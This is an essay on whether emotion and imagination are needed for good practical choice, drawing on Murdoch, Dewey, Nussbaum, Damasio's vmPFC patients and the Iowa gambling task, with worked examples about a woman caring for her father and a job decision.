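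Sometimes a person has to correct what she notices. Iris Murdoch's best-known example, in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), is a mother who thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law good-hearted but common, noisy and childish. She always behaves perfectly towards her, and Murdoch lets us suppose that the young woman has since emigrated or died, so the mother's behaviour has no chance to change. But the mother suspects herself of snobbery and jealousy, and deliberately looks again. She gradually comes to see the young woman as spontaneous rather than undignified, and cheerful rather than noisy.

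Bagnoli explains that Murdoch was attacking philosophers who reduced action to outward performance. If they were right, the mother would have had nothing left to do, because her conduct was already faultless. She has always accepted that she should be fair to her daughter-in-law, but she now thinks fairness requires seeing her justly as well as being polite to her. Ruth might go through something similar. She has been thinking of her father as stubborn because he refuses to discuss the care home. When she thinks about it again, she sees a man who has run his own house for fifty years and is frightened of having to ask permission to make toast. Once she sees this, arranging things behind his back no longer looks to her like taking care of him.

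Murdoch describes the mother's attention as loving as well as just, but it is hard to tell from the example how much love contributes to her change of view. The mother begins by distrusting one of her feelings, and a fair-minded biographer might revise her view of a dead politician in much the same way without becoming fond of him. Murdoch admits that some people would say the mother is deluding herself, and replies that she is describing a case in which the mother is not. Murdoch can stipulate this in an example, but Ruth has to check whether her new view of her father is accurate, for instance by asking him about the toast.

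### What Ruth already cares about

Feelings can also help Ruth find out what she already cares about. Bennett Helm's *Emotional Reason* (2001) argues that to care about something is to have a pattern of rationally connected emotions. If Ruth fears for her father's safety, she is committed to feeling relieved when he is safe and angry with anyone who carelessly puts him at risk. If she feared for him but felt nothing when the danger passed, we would start to doubt that she cared about his safety.

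Vierkant, reviewing *Emotional Reason*, describes Helm's contrast between a chess computer and a dog. The computer pursues its goals rationally but doesn't care about them. The dog wants to get out of the house because it values the fresh air. Going out matters to the dog or, in Helm's term, has "import" for it. He thinks emotions both respond to import and help give things import, so a single emotion can be mistaken when it doesn't fit the overall pattern.

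Ruth can use this to test a specification. In June her father spends a fortnight in the care home while she is abroad, and he doesn't fall. She expected to feel relieved, and she does a little, but mostly she feels sad. When he is back in his own kitchen and rings her to complain about the bins, she is delighted. Her sadness and delight would be odd if she cared only about his safety, and they suggest that she also cares about him running his own life.

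But Ruth may instead be sad because the home reminded her that her father will die, which he will do wherever he lives. Helm accepts that felt reactions are not enough and that practical reason also needs explicit judgements about what should matter. Vierkant objects that when feelings and judgements conflict, nothing in Helm's theory guarantees a sensible outcome, even though the people in Helm's examples always reach one. Ruth could conclude that the care home is wrong for her father, or she could conclude that her sadness is sentimental and slowly train herself out of it. Either would make her feelings and judgements consistent. Vierkant concludes that Helm is really relying on coherence, which Helm criticises other philosophers for relying on.

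### Learning from experience

Millgram replies to Broadie that the missing premise can come from experience. Suppose he wants an entertaining evening and the theatre is showing Mummenschanz, a troupe whose members mime inanimate objects. He has never seen anything like it, and he can't tell from a description whether it would entertain him. He can find out by going. A friend who has seen the show could also tell him, but he would then be relying on the friend's experience.

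He thinks people can acquire new ends in this way as well as specify old ones. Michelle, an acquaintance of his, looked after office plants for a living. She tried to save a tree that had lost nearly all its leaves, because replacing it would have been expensive. When it recovered she was thrilled and decided that her next job would involve caring for living things. Pat was a dancer who supported herself by waitressing. She started each job with enthusiasm, came to hate it and got herself sacked, and the jobs got shorter and shorter. She took a long time to see that waitressing was making her miserable, and gave it up on the first day of a new job, before she had taken an order.

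Millgram argues that Michelle's pleasure is a sign that looking after trees is worthwhile, rather than her goal. This answers the objection that she only discovered a new way to get pleasure, which she already wanted. He compares pleasure with the feeling of conviction. People usually end an enquiry with more convictions than they had at the start, but they are after the truth. It would be peculiar to spend time with persuasive salesmen just to become convinced of more things. Pleasure can also be misleading, as a drug addict's is.

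In July, Ruth tries having her father live in her spare room. By the third week she is sitting in the car outside her house for ten minutes before going in, and her father, who can't find anything in her kitchen, has stopped cooking. In the interview *Practical Rationality and Division of Labor*, Millgram suggests small experiments of this kind, in which people try out parts of a big goal first to see whether they disappoint. Ruth's dread is evidence about living together, but it is weaker evidence about what is good for her father, because different things are desirable for different people. His giving up cooking is better evidence of that.

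By August she can say what taking good care of him means. He should run his own house and his own day for as long as he can, with someone looking in each morning and evening. The people who help him should speak to him and not about him. She will visit as his daughter, and leave the bathing and the tablets to the carers. If he falls again or starts to get lost, she will reconsider. She now has something to calculate, such as which carers she can afford and how much handrails would reduce the risk of another fall.

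Feeling contributed at several points, but Millgram's argument does not show that it had to. He uses "pleasure" to mean a judgement, made during an experience, that something about it is desirable. No particular sensation has to accompany this judgement, and people can be unaware of it at the time. He calls it a feeling, but his answer to Broadie depends on its being a judgement that responds to experience. If someone living with her father could reliably judge, without feeling anything, that the arrangement was bad for them both, she would have the premise Broadie asked for. Perhaps no human can do this reliably, in which case feeling would be necessary in the causal sense.

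### Is coherence enough?

Ruth could not do without all this by relying on Richardson's standard alone. She could list her ends and choose the specification that makes them fit together best. Besides her father's welfare, she has a marriage, a job and a wish to be fair to her brother. The arrangement she settled on fits these well enough, but so does moving her father to the care home, visiting on Sundays and deciding that good care mainly means safety. If he minds, she can make everything fit by giving his objections less importance. Kolnai worried about this kind of deceit, and a demand for coherence alone would not prevent it.

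*Practical Reasoning Through Coherent Goal Specification* (2001), a doctoral dissertation, argues that coherence as philosophers normally conceive it cannot be sufficient for rationality, because a minor change in circumstances can radically change which set of goals is most coherent. If Ruth's brother moved to the next street, a quite different set of goals might become the most coherent, and she would be revising her goals from month to month to keep up.

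Richardson has an answer to the first problem. In his dissertation, Ruth does not start from nothing, because a trained perception of the situation makes her aware of the ends that bear on it. Some of these may be firm enough to resist adjustment. For example, if she is certain that nobody should treat her father as if he weren't there, she has a reason to reject arrangements that ignore him. But this certainty has to come from something other than coherence. Ruth's came from embarrassment over a cup of tea. A colleague who had learned the same principle on a nursing course could be just as certain of it and use it in the same way without feeling embarrassed. Reasoning by coherence therefore needs some judgements of value to work on, but the person who makes them need not feel them.

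People would need perception even if there were a single highest end. Crifasi (1998), in *Are Ends Subject to Deliberation in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics*, argues against Wiggins that Aristotle may have believed in such an end. Crifasi still gives a vital role to what he calls "situational appreciation", because circumstances affect how anyone can achieve that end.

### Could an analyst work it out by asking?

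A decision analyst would instead ask Ruth what she means by good care and why each part of it matters, until they had a list. Suppose Ruth has narrowed the choice to the care home and her father's own house, and the list to his risk of a fall and his control over his day. The analyst asks her to imagine the worst result on both counts, a 25 per cent risk and no control, and to say which she would rather improve. Ruth says that giving him full control would be worth twice as much as cutting the risk to 10 per cent, so control gets a weight of two-thirds and risk gets one-third. If the care home has a 10 per cent risk but gives him no control, it scores 0.33. His own house, with a 25 per cent risk and full control, scores 0.67. If handrails and an alarm cut that risk to 15 per cent, and each percentage point matters equally, the house scores 0.89.

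This is useful and makes self-deception harder. Once Ruth has written down what good care includes and how much each part matters, she can't quietly redefine it as whatever is cheapest. But when the analyst asks what good care means, Ruth has to supply the specification herself. If the analyst had interviewed her in April, before she had seen the care home or tried the spare room, she would probably have talked about falls. The same method would then have turned a worse understanding of good care into equally exact numbers.

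The answers do not have to come from Ruth's feelings. She could cite her church's teaching that children should respect their parents' wishes, or she could let her father answer for himself. Asking him makes sense anyway, since he is the one who has to live there. When the analyst asks him, he puts keeping his cat first. Ruth's feelings had not drawn her attention to the cat, so asking him brought up something she had missed. Emotion still plays a part in the decision, since he wants to keep the cat mainly because he is fond of it.

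## What does imagination contribute to a decision?

Ruth found out what the care home and the spare room were like by trying them both. People choosing a career or a spouse can rarely do that, so they try the options out in their heads. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), the American pragmatist philosopher John Dewey describes deliberation itself as a "dramatic rehearsal (in imagination)" of competing lines of action. Rehearsal lets people reject an action before they have done something they can't take back.

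### Dewey's dramatic rehearsal

According to Dewey, people start to deliberate when their habits and impulses pull in different directions and they have too many preferences to simply carry on. Clare, the woman with the two job offers, likes the bank's salary but also likes the idea of teaching. She imagines her first week at the bank and notices what attracts her or puts her off, then does the same for the school. Dewey compares this to getting to know a road by travelling along it. She chooses when she can picture a course of action with nothing serious in the way.

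This can go wrong if one thing fills Clare's imagination. She might think about the salary so much that she can't think about the evenings. Dewey calls a choice made this way unreasonable. A reasonable choice takes account of all the competing tendencies, though it may change them. A reasonable choice can still turn out badly if she lacks information.

Dewey was arguing against Jeremy Bentham and other utilitarians, who he thought had confused deliberation with calculating future pleasures and pains. In a later chapter of *Human Nature and Conduct*, he compares someone deliberating to an actor, and someone calculating to a clerk filling in a ledger. When Clare imagines her manager at the bank talking over her in meetings, she feels annoyed now rather than estimating how annoyed she will be next year, and she can learn something about herself from that annoyance. Dewey thought that people's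 forecasts are better evidence of their present character than of the future. A considerate man looks for ways his plans might hurt people because the thought of hurting them upsets him, while an executive absorbed in a scheme may not think about such harm at all.

Dewey also asks why a sympathetic man who reasons as Bentham recommends should not harden himself, so that other people's suffering no longer counts as a loss to him. This is a good objection to counting only the agent's own future feelings. It does not work against expected utility theory, which allows the man to value other people's welfare for its own sake. If he does, becoming callous would be a bad outcome by his present standards, however comfortable he felt afterwards.

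Dewey's point about ends is harder to answer. A man who has decided to go for a walk can easily compare routes. If he is wondering whether to walk at all or stay with a friend whose long confinement has made him poor company, he doesn't yet know what he is trying to achieve. Similarly, an investor can calculate whether to buy a bond or a stock because he has already decided to be an investor. Someone choosing between being a merchant and a school teacher, almost exactly Clare's choice, is deciding what sort of person to become. Dewey calls such deliberation "a work of discovery". He did not object to using calculation to state future results more exactly.

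Clare's table of scores compares unlike things, so Dewey was too quick to assume that calculation needs a single unit such as pleasure. But the table needs weights, and imagining each job is one way to find out what they should be.

### Frogs, bad news and job offers

Dewey focused on people torn between several courses of action. Vogt (2026), in *Deliberative Imagination*, argues that imagination also helps people before they have any options to compare and after they have decided.

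Imagination first helps people understand their situation. After a rainy day, a woman imagines that there are frogs on her dark patio and walks carefully to avoid treading on one. A man tries to imagine how his remarks sounded to a colleague, to work out whether he owes her an apology. Vogt calls this diagnostic imagination. It should usually respond to evidence. If the man learns that his colleague didn't hear the remarks, he should change his picture of how she feels. But wishes and fears also affect what people can imagine. Someone may be unable to imagine that a friend she loves has betrayed her, or may immediately imagine the worst.

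People also rehearse what they have already decided to do, which Vogt calls imaginative anticipation. Suppose someone has to tell a friend with a heart condition about a fatal accident. She runs through the conversation several times and prepares for the unlikely possibility that the shock will make her friend ill. An expected utility calculation would also justify preparing for an unlikely outcome if it were serious enough. But Vogt points out that rehearsing can make a person better able to go through with the conversation. A calculation would not do that, since someone can work out that she ought to break the news and still lose her nerve.

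Vogt calls it an imagination test when a person imagines an outcome to see whether she would like it. Someone with job offers in two cities pictures living in each. Someone tempted to lie imagines being a person who lied on that occasion, and finds she doesn't want to be that person. "Liking" here includes enjoyment, but it can also include whether a choice fits the person's values or her hopes for herself.

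Vogt describes several ways in which people come to evaluate what they imagine:

- They may have an immediate feeling about it. Someone who recoils from the thought of being married to her suitor has good reason to refuse him. Someone with toothache who shudders at the thought of the dentist should probably still go.
- They may give it a rating. A student who has to take a philosophy course, and has no idea whether she would prefer ethics or epistemology, can collect information until she is able to picture each course and judge it.
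- They may imagine the liking itself. Someone who wonders about winning the lottery can ask whether he would be bored, bearing in mind research on how happy winners really are.

Only the first of these depends on how the person feels while imagining. The student could decide coolly. So even if people need imagination to choose well, it does not follow that they need emotion.

### What Gradgrind was afraid of

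Clare has had plenty of evenings at home, so she can imagine losing some of them. She knows much less about the lives of the children she would teach or the people who would owe the bank money. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum thinks novels can help with this.

Nussbaum's (1995) main example in *La imaginación literaria en la vida pública* is Charles Dickens's *Hard Times* (1854). Thomas Gradgrind, an educator who believes in political economy, has a pupil called Bitzer who can define a horse as a four-footed grass-eater with forty teeth. When Gradgrind's own children show signs of imagination, he wonders whether a storybook has got into the house. Nussbaum argues that he is right to be worried, because a novel invites its readers to put themselves in the place of people unlike them. Readers share some general hopes and fears with the characters, but have to learn how the characters' circumstances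 help or frustrate those hopes. Works of history do this less often, she thinks, because they mostly record what happened and seldom show its effect on someone's inner life.

In another scene, a teacher tells Sissy Jupe, a girl from the circus, that only twenty-five people in a town of a million have starved to death in the streets. She answers that it must have been just as hard on those who starved. When he tells her that only five hundred out of a hundred thousand sea travellers drowned, she says that the percentage means nothing to the relations and friends of the dead. In a passage from *Poetic Justice* that West (1997) quotes at length in *Law and Fancy*, Nussbaum comments that intellect without emotion is "value-blind".

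Kidder, in *Martha Nussbaum on Dickens's Hard Times*, finds it convincing that the novel attacks the central idea of utilitarianism, that the human good consists in satisfying as many preferences as possible. But Nussbaum says she opposes a crude form of utilitarianism, not the work of economists such as Adam Smith. She thinks economists should build their models on the kind of information about people that novels contain. She also thinks Dickens's excessive hostility to formal models kept him from seeing that public institutions might solve problems he left to private charity.

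West, a law professor who largely sympathises with Nussbaum, thinks she ends up closer to the teacher's view than to Sissy's. Nussbaum remarks that five hundred deaths in a hundred thousand is a very high rate for sea crossings, but she also accepts that a low risk of death can be worth taking for large social gains. West says she therefore differs from the teacher only over which death rates are acceptable.

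West is right that Nussbaum accepts trade-offs, but Nussbaum can reply that someone still has to decide what number is acceptable. The risk of drowning in the teacher's example is 0.5 per cent, two hundred times the risk of starving. The teacher can work that out by arithmetic, but not how much a death matters compared with a cheaper ticket. Nussbaum thinks people without fear and compassion would have to pick a figure arbitrarily. But Sissy could have learned from other people how bad bereavement is, and the people running a shipping company could use that information without feeling anything.

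Artists in other media also try to do what Nussbaum describes. An essay in The Point discusses *Project Nim* (2011), a film about a chimpanzee raised in human homes who learned to sign. He later went to a vaccine-testing laboratory, where the chimps lived alone in small, bare cages. Staff put up drawings to help themselves recognise the signs, and the camera lingers on the ones for "hug" and "play". The essay argues that this helps viewers understand the wrong done to him and does not merely stir their feelings. A report could include the same facts, but the director had to notice that those two drawings mattered, and a report on the cages and the vaccine trials might well have left them out.

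### Do novels make people better at this?

Nussbaum also claims that reading novels develops the ability to imagine other people's lives. West thinks she asserts this without showing it. One summer West read a novel in which a boy drowns in Chesapeake Bay, and a newspaper report about two children who drowned there. She cried over both, but much more over the real children. She doubts that reading fiction trained her to react this way, and thinks the more likely reason is that she has young children and is afraid of deep water. She accepts, though, that novels can teach readers about people they would otherwise know little about. *Fancy justice* (1997) adds that Nussbaum attributes the effect to an aesthetic element in literature but fails to identify that element.

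In 2013 the psychologists David Comer Kidd and Emanuele Castano published five experiments in *Science* that seemed to support her. Participants read short passages and then, in most of the experiments, looked at 36 photographs of eyes and chose which of four words best described what each person was thinking or feeling. In the first experiment, with 86 participants, those who read literary fiction got about two more answers right on average than those who read non-fiction.

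Other researchers have not been able to repeat this. Maria Eugenia Panero and colleagues (2016) combined the work of three research groups, with 792 participants, and found that literary fiction had no significant advantage over popular fiction, non-fiction or reading nothing. Kidd and Castano replied that the replication had not followed their methods properly. Colin Camerer and colleagues (2018) then repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* with much larger samples. Thirteen showed a significant effect in the original direction, but Kidd and Castano's did not.

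Panero's group did find that people who recognised more authors' names, a sign that they had read more over their lives, scored higher on the test. Years of reading may improve people's understanding of others, or people who already understand others well may enjoy novels more. So Nussbaum could still be right about the effect of reading over a lifetime, but the best-known experiments give her little support. The test is also a poor measure of what she has in mind, because it measures how well people read faces. A confidence trickster may be very good at that, and someone who is bad at it may still know from a novel what losing a home does to a family.

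### Imagining a future self

Even if Clare is good at imagining other people, she may be bad at imagining herself in five years' time. Bence Nanay argues in *The role of imagination in decision making* (2016) that people decide by imagining themselves in the situations each option would lead to. Vogt reports that Nanay considers this unreliable, mainly because people have to imagine their future selves, and thinks decisions are "extremely unlikely to yield the optimal outcome reliably".

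Dewey had given reasons for similar doubts. How much someone enjoys an outcome depends on her state and circumstances when it arrives, and both can change regardless of what she decides now. For example, people choose things while hungry and receive them when full.

The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson have studied such predictions, which they call affective forecasts. In a study published in 1998, they and several colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they expected to be in the first few years after getting or being refused tenure. They compared the answers with the happiness of people who had received the decision within the previous five years. On a scale from 1 to 7, the averages were roughly as follows.

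| | Got tenure | Refused tenure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted happiness | 5.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Reported happiness | 5.2 | 4.7 | 0.5 |

Different people made the predictions and reported the outcomes, so the study does not show how wrong any individual was. As a group, the assistant professors were right that getting tenure would be better, but they expected it to make about five times as much difference as it seems to have made. This mistake is harmless if someone is simply choosing between getting tenure and not getting it, but it matters a great deal if he is deciding whether to give up six years of weekends to improve his chances.

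In a later study, Gilbert, Wilson and two colleagues (2009) asked women to predict how much they would enjoy a speed date with a particular man. Some saw his photograph and a profile, so they could imagine the date. Others learned only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him. The second group's errors were about half as large. Clare could similarly ask people who have recently started at the bank and the school how they like their jobs, instead of relying on what she imagines.

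L. A. Paul raises a different problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Suppose Clare's sister is wondering whether to have her first child. Paul argues that she can't know what being a parent will be like for her until she is one, and that having a child may also change what she cares about. Paul concludes that she can't choose rationally in the usual way, by imagining what each outcome would be like and assigning it a value. She could instead decide whether she wants to discover what parenthood is like.

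If Paul is right, the calculative model does not help Clare's sister either, because it requires her to assign a utility to becoming a parent and she has no good way of doing so. Looking up how satisfied other parents are would help her predict how she will feel, but it would not settle whether to trust the preferences she has now or those she would have afterwards.

Vogt accepts that imagination can fail in choices like this, but says most decisions are different. People can imagine fairly well whether they are fit enough today to climb the stairs to the seventh floor. They can work out that they should apologise to a colleague without seeing things entirely from the colleague's perspective, and the limits of imagination can be a poor excuse for not apologising. On her view, imagination only has to be good enough for the decision at hand. It can also improve after the decision, since someone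 who decides to study chemistry can reconsider as she learns what it is like.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks imagination is useless. It doesn't help Clare's sister much, since nobody can try out having a child and then change her mind. People also still have to work out when their imagination is good enough. Clare has often stayed late at work, so she can probably trust her picture of an evening at the bank. But she has never taught a class of thirty, so it would help her to spend a day at the school first.

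Sometimes it is hard to tell whether imagination has failed. Magnus (2024), in *Pragmatism, moral imagination, and existential choices*, adapts a case from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. A scientist with a comfortable job gets an offer from a university in a livelier city, with higher pay and more colleagues in her field. All the reasons seem to favour moving, so she accepts. She then regrets it, remembers that she likes the life she has, and withdraws. Magnus considers the objection that inertia held her back and that she had not properly imagined the new life. But her regret also fits the possibility that she had failed to imagine leaving the old one until she had agreed to go.

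### Is imagining a way of calculating?

So far, it seems a calculative model could use much of what imagination does. Clare can imagine each job, score what she imagines and put the scores in her table. With weights of 0.2 for pay, 0.3 for interest and 0.5 for family, the school came out ahead by 7.1 to 5.1. Suppose she now pictures an evening after a day's teaching and notices a pile of marking on the kitchen table. She improves her estimate by lowering the school's score for family time from 8 to 6, which reduces its total to 6.1.

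Vogt adds in a note that philosophers disagree about whether thinking through what would happen if something were true is a kind of imagining. If it is, then rational choice theory already has a place for imagination, because it requires considering what each act would lead to. Simulation can also happen without anyone picturing anything, as when a water company runs a thousand simulated winters to decide how high to build a dam.

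Dewey would probably say that Clare loses something when she turns her reactions into scores. That seems right, because a 6 for family time doesn't record that marking is the problem. If the school offered to let her mark during the day, she would need to remember why she lowered the score. But she can write the reason next to the number, as a careful decision analyst would ask her to.

### What was missing from the list

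A calculation can only compare the options someone has put in the table. While picturing the bank, Clare notices that what she dreads is being away from home five days a week, and she thinks of asking about working four. She gives the four-day job 7 for pay, 6 for interest and 7 for family. It scores 6.7, against the school's 6.1.

She then imagines an ordinary Thursday at the bank, telephoning a couple who have fallen behind with their mortgage. This makes her realise that she cares whether her work helps anyone, which she had left out. She gives this a weight of 0.2 and reduces the other weights by a fifth to make room. If the school scores 8 for helping people and the bank 3, the school wins by about 6.5 to 6.0. The answer has changed twice under the same formula because Clare thought of something that was not in the table.

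Vogt describes how people look for more options when they dislike all the ones they have. In her example, people in antiquity could not decide to fly, but they could imagine flying and what a tool for it might look like. Such imagining can lead to inventions and trials until, much later, people can choose to fly. Vogt adds that people don't always need to look for more options. Someone who can't imagine betraying a friend, and who on reflection endorses the values behind this, has no reason to try harder to imagine it.

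A procedure can also bring up things that people have missed. Magnus discusses the philosopher Matthew Brown, who draws on Dewey to advise scientists on decisions that involve values. Brown asks them to consider how they understand their task, what options they have, which standards are relevant and whom their work will affect. His book ends with a worksheet, a quarter of which is about the people affected. If Clare filled in something similar, she would probably think of the bank's customers without having to picture a telephone call. She might still not think of the couple with the mortgage, because the worksheet only prompts her to ask who is affected, and she has to come up with the answers herself.

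It is therefore hard to show that imagination is strictly needed even here. A program that listed every combination of employer and working hours would include four days at the bank. Someone would first have to decide that working hours were worth varying, but Clare could have got that idea from a colleague or the staff handbook. Vogt claims only that imagination often helps people decide well, not that it achieves anything other kinds of thinking could not achieve in principle. Clare's case supports her claim, since Clare had not thought of asking a colleague or opening the handbook.

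## What happens to choice when emotional processing is damaged?

Clare's reactions to what she imagined helped her choose between two jobs. Some people with damage to the front of the brain can still work out what each option would lead to, but they react less to these outcomes than they used to, and many choose badly. The best known is a man Damasio calls Elliot in *Descartes' Error*.

### Elliot

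Elliot had a wife, children and a good job when he began having severe headaches and neglecting his work. A benign tumour the size of a small orange was pressing on his frontal lobes from below. Surgeons removed it, along with the brain tissue it had damaged. Scans showed damage on both sides, worse on the right, and especially in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC). This area, low down near the middle of the frontal lobes, is involved in emotion and in comparing options.

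After the operation Elliot could talk and move as well as before, but he needed prompting to get ready for work. If he had to sort a client's documents, he might start reading one and go on all day, or spend an afternoon wondering whether to sort them by date or by size. He lost his job and then others. He collected junk. He went into business with a disreputable partner despite his friends' warnings and lost all his savings. He divorced, married a woman his family disapproved of, and divorced again.

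Tests didn't reveal the hidden intellectual fault Damasio expected. Elliot's IQ was in the superior range, and his memory, attention and language were normal. He easily passed a card-sorting test that patients with frontal damage often fail because they can't switch when the examiner changes the rule. He could also use limited knowledge to make sensible estimates for questions like how many giraffes live in New York City.

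Damasio's colleagues then tested whether Elliot still understood social life. He could think of as many ways as other people to placate a spouse after breaking her flower pot. He was better than they were at considering the consequences of keeping money that a bank cashier had handed over by mistake. His reasoning about moral dilemmas was advanced. At the end of one session, after producing plenty of workable options, he said, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

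Elliot also described his ruin so calmly that Damasio felt he himself was suffering more than Elliot was. When researchers showed him pictures of burning houses and people about to drown, Elliot said such things had once stirred strong emotions in him but no longer did. Damasio sums up Elliot's condition as "to know but not to feel".

Elliot's case counts against the strongest version of the identification claim, because he could still say what was worth doing and why. But he had learned this before his illness, while his emotions were intact. In 1999 Steven Anderson, Damasio and others described two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were sixteen months old. Like Elliot, they behaved in ways that harmed themselves and others, but unlike him, they did badly on tests of moral reasoning. This supports the developmental claim that people need emotion to become good judges.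 But the evidence comes from only two people, and their injuries may have stopped them from learning from reward and punishment in general.

By 1994 Damasio had studied twelve patients with damage like Elliot's, and all of them had both poor judgement and flattened emotion. This suggests that the loss of emotion impairs judgement, but the same brain area could support both, so an injury there could damage both without either loss causing the other. Elliot had also lost the core of his right frontal lobe, so his damage extended well beyond the vmPFC.

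### Half an hour over two dates

Another of Damasio's patients with vmPFC damage drove to the laboratory on icy roads one winter day. A woman ahead of him skidded on a patch of ice, braked in a panic and went into a ditch. He drove calmly over the same patch, following the correct procedure, and described it all just as calmly when he arrived.

The next day Damasio offered him a choice of two dates for his next visit, a few days apart. The patient took out his appointment book and spent nearly half an hour listing reasons for and against each date, including his other engagements and the possible weather. The researchers finally told him to come on the second date. He said "That's fine", put the book away and left.

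Damasio thinks this shows the limits of pure reason, but the patient was also calculating badly. If a better date would have saved him ten minutes of inconvenience, it wasn't worth spending half an hour to find, and he could have worked this out by including the value of his time. The harder problem is that working out when to stop also takes time, and so does working out whether that is worth doing. Something has to end the process without further calculation. For most people this would be boredom, or embarrassment at keeping everyone waiting. A habit of taking the first free date would also have worked, so the patient needed some way of stopping, but not necessarily a feeling.

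### How a bodily signal might shorten the list

In Damasio (1996), in *The Somatic Marker Hypothesis and the Possible Functions of the Prefrontal Cortex*, the explanation for such failures is that these patients have lost a kind of bodily signal. "Somatic" means bodily. Suppose Martin once put his savings into a friend's restaurant and lost them, and his cousin now wants him to invest in a bar. According to the hypothesis, this is what happens:

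1. When the restaurant failed, Martin felt sick with worry. His vmPFC stored a link between ventures of that kind and that bodily state.
2. As his cousin describes the bar, Martin remembers relevant facts and pictures what could happen. The stored link reactivates the old emotion through other brain areas, such as the amygdala.
3. His stomach tightens, and his brain registers the change. Damasio calls this the "body loop". Sometimes the brain areas that sense the body simply adopt the same pattern of activity while the body stays as it was. He calls this the "as if body loop".
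4. The signal marks the imagined outcome as bad. Martin may notice it as an alarm, or it may influence him without his noticing.
5. He rejects the bar quickly, and compares the remaining investments in the ordinary way.

If Martin has ten possible investments and each could turn out in five ways, he has fifty outcomes to assess. If emotional signals rule out seven of the investments, he has only fifteen outcomes left. Without the signals, Damasio thinks, the options would all look much the same, and Martin would have to reason through every one. That would be slow and might ignore his past experience. Damasio often sees slow, error-prone decisions of this kind in patients with vmPFC damage, and regards random or impulsive choices as a related pattern.

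Under the hypothesis, people still calculate, after the signals have shortened the list of options. The hypothesis also gives feeling a smaller role than people often suppose. Damasio thinks many everyday decisions involve no feeling, because a bodily state or its substitute can affect a choice without reaching consciousness. He describes how bumblebees use a simple reward signal to learn which colour of flower to land on after as few as three visits. If a signal that nobody feels can guide choices, then choosing well depends on having something that marks options as good or bad based on experience, but not necessarily on feeling it.

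### Four decks of cards

In 1994 Antoine Bechara, Damasio and two colleagues at the University of Iowa published a test that these patients failed, although they had passed the standard ones. In the Iowa gambling task, a player starts with $2,000 in play money and takes cards one at a time from four decks, trying to finish with as much money as possible. Every card pays her some money, and some also cost her money. Nobody tells her which decks are good, or that the game will end after 100 cards.

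| Deck | Gain per card | Losses in every ten cards | Net result per ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, from $25 to $75, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Six patients with vmPFC damage played, along with 44 healthy people and nine people with damage elsewhere in the brain. Both comparison groups came to prefer decks C and D, while the vmPFC patients kept preferring A and B. One patient, generally thought to be Elliot, played again several times over the following six months and did not improve.

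*Decision making in frontotemporal dementia* sets out three explanations that Bechara's team considered: the patients might be unusually attracted by rewards, insensitive to punishment, or insensitive to the future in general. The team tested these with a reversed version of the task, in which the losses came immediately, the gains came later, and the good decks had the larger immediate losses. Healthy players learned to choose the good decks anyway, but the patients still preferred the bad ones. This suggests that the patients weren't simply chasing big wins, and that immediate outcomes had too much influence on them.

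The Iowa researchers also looked for the bodily signals themselves. Emotion makes people sweat, usually too little to notice, but electrodes on the skin can detect it because sweat conducts electricity. Healthy players sweated after they won or lost money. As the game went on, they also began to sweat just before taking a card from a bad deck. According to *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, patients with vmPFC damage also sweated after wins and losses, but never began to sweat before taking a card from a bad deck.

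In 1997 Bechara's team compared ten healthy players with six vmPFC patients, and asked them what they knew and felt about the game after the first 20 cards and then after every ten. The healthy players began to sweat before choosing from the bad decks, and to avoid them, while they still said they had no idea what was happening. *Decomposing decision-making in preschoolers* calls this the "pre-hunch" stage. By about the fiftieth card they had a hunch that decks A and B were riskier, and by about the eightieth seven of them could explain why. The other three never could, but still chose well. None of the patients sweated before choosing, and the three who worked out which decks were bad kept choosing from them.

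The results from healthy players seem to show that bodily signals can guide people's choices before they know which decks are bad. Critics have concentrated on this finding, but the patients' results matter more for whether choice needs emotion, because they seem to show that knowing which decks are bad is not enough to make people avoid them.

### What did the players know?

Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) suspected that healthy players knew more than Bechara's team had realised. As *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* explains, they thought the original questions were too vague. A player asked to say all she knows about the game may not mention a suspicion about deck B. Maia and McClelland had two groups of 20 people play. They asked one group the original questions, and asked the other to rate each deck, explain the ratings, and estimate the deck's average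 gains and losses and how many losses it would bring in ten cards.

When players in the second group chose well, they could nearly always say something that would have justified the choice. They also identified the best decks more reliably in their answers than in their choices. Unconscious signals are therefore not needed to explain healthy players' success, because the players could be acting on what they consciously know.

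Damasio's defenders have replied that this does not refute his hypothesis. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* points out that critics seem to assume that somatic markers must be unconscious or must replace reasoning. Martin could be aware of both the tightness in his stomach and what happened to the restaurant. Maia and McClelland also didn't measure sweating or test any patients, so they did not explain why three patients who knew which decks were bad kept choosing from them. But this evidence comes from only three people, and some healthy players also occasionally take a card from a bad deck to see what happens.

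There is also some doubt about what the sweating means. Ian Tomb and colleagues (2002) changed the amounts so that the good decks had the larger gains and losses. Players still learned to choose the good decks, but they sweated more before choosing from them. The sweating may therefore reflect how much is at stake on the next card, rather than a warning that the deck is bad. A defender could reply that, consistent with the hypothesis, signals can mark an option as attractive as well as dangerous, but then sweating alone can't show which of the two a signal means.

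Barnaby Dunn, Tim Dalgleish and Andrew Lawrence (2006) reviewed the evidence and found the hypothesis attractive but in need of better support. They noted that nobody had shown that the bodily response causes the good choices. The response might come from expecting a loss, in which case patients who never learned to expect one would not sweat. They also reported that people with spinal cord injuries, whose brains receive much less information from their bodies, had played the gambling task about as well as anyone else.

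Damasio can answer that their brains were using the "as if" loop. He may be right, but this makes the theory much harder to test, because it can then explain good choices with or without a bodily response. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a 2025 review, rejects the hypothesis altogether. The review treats the hypothesis as a weaker version of the nineteenth-century James–Lange theory, which says that emotional feelings come from sensing changes in one's body, and argues that the evidence against an important role for such changes is overwhelming. If so, Martin's brain has already evaluated the bar by the time his stomach tightens, and the tightening adds little. That evaluation could itself be emotional, though, so rejecting the hypothesis does not rule out a role for emotion.

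### Moving the losses to the start

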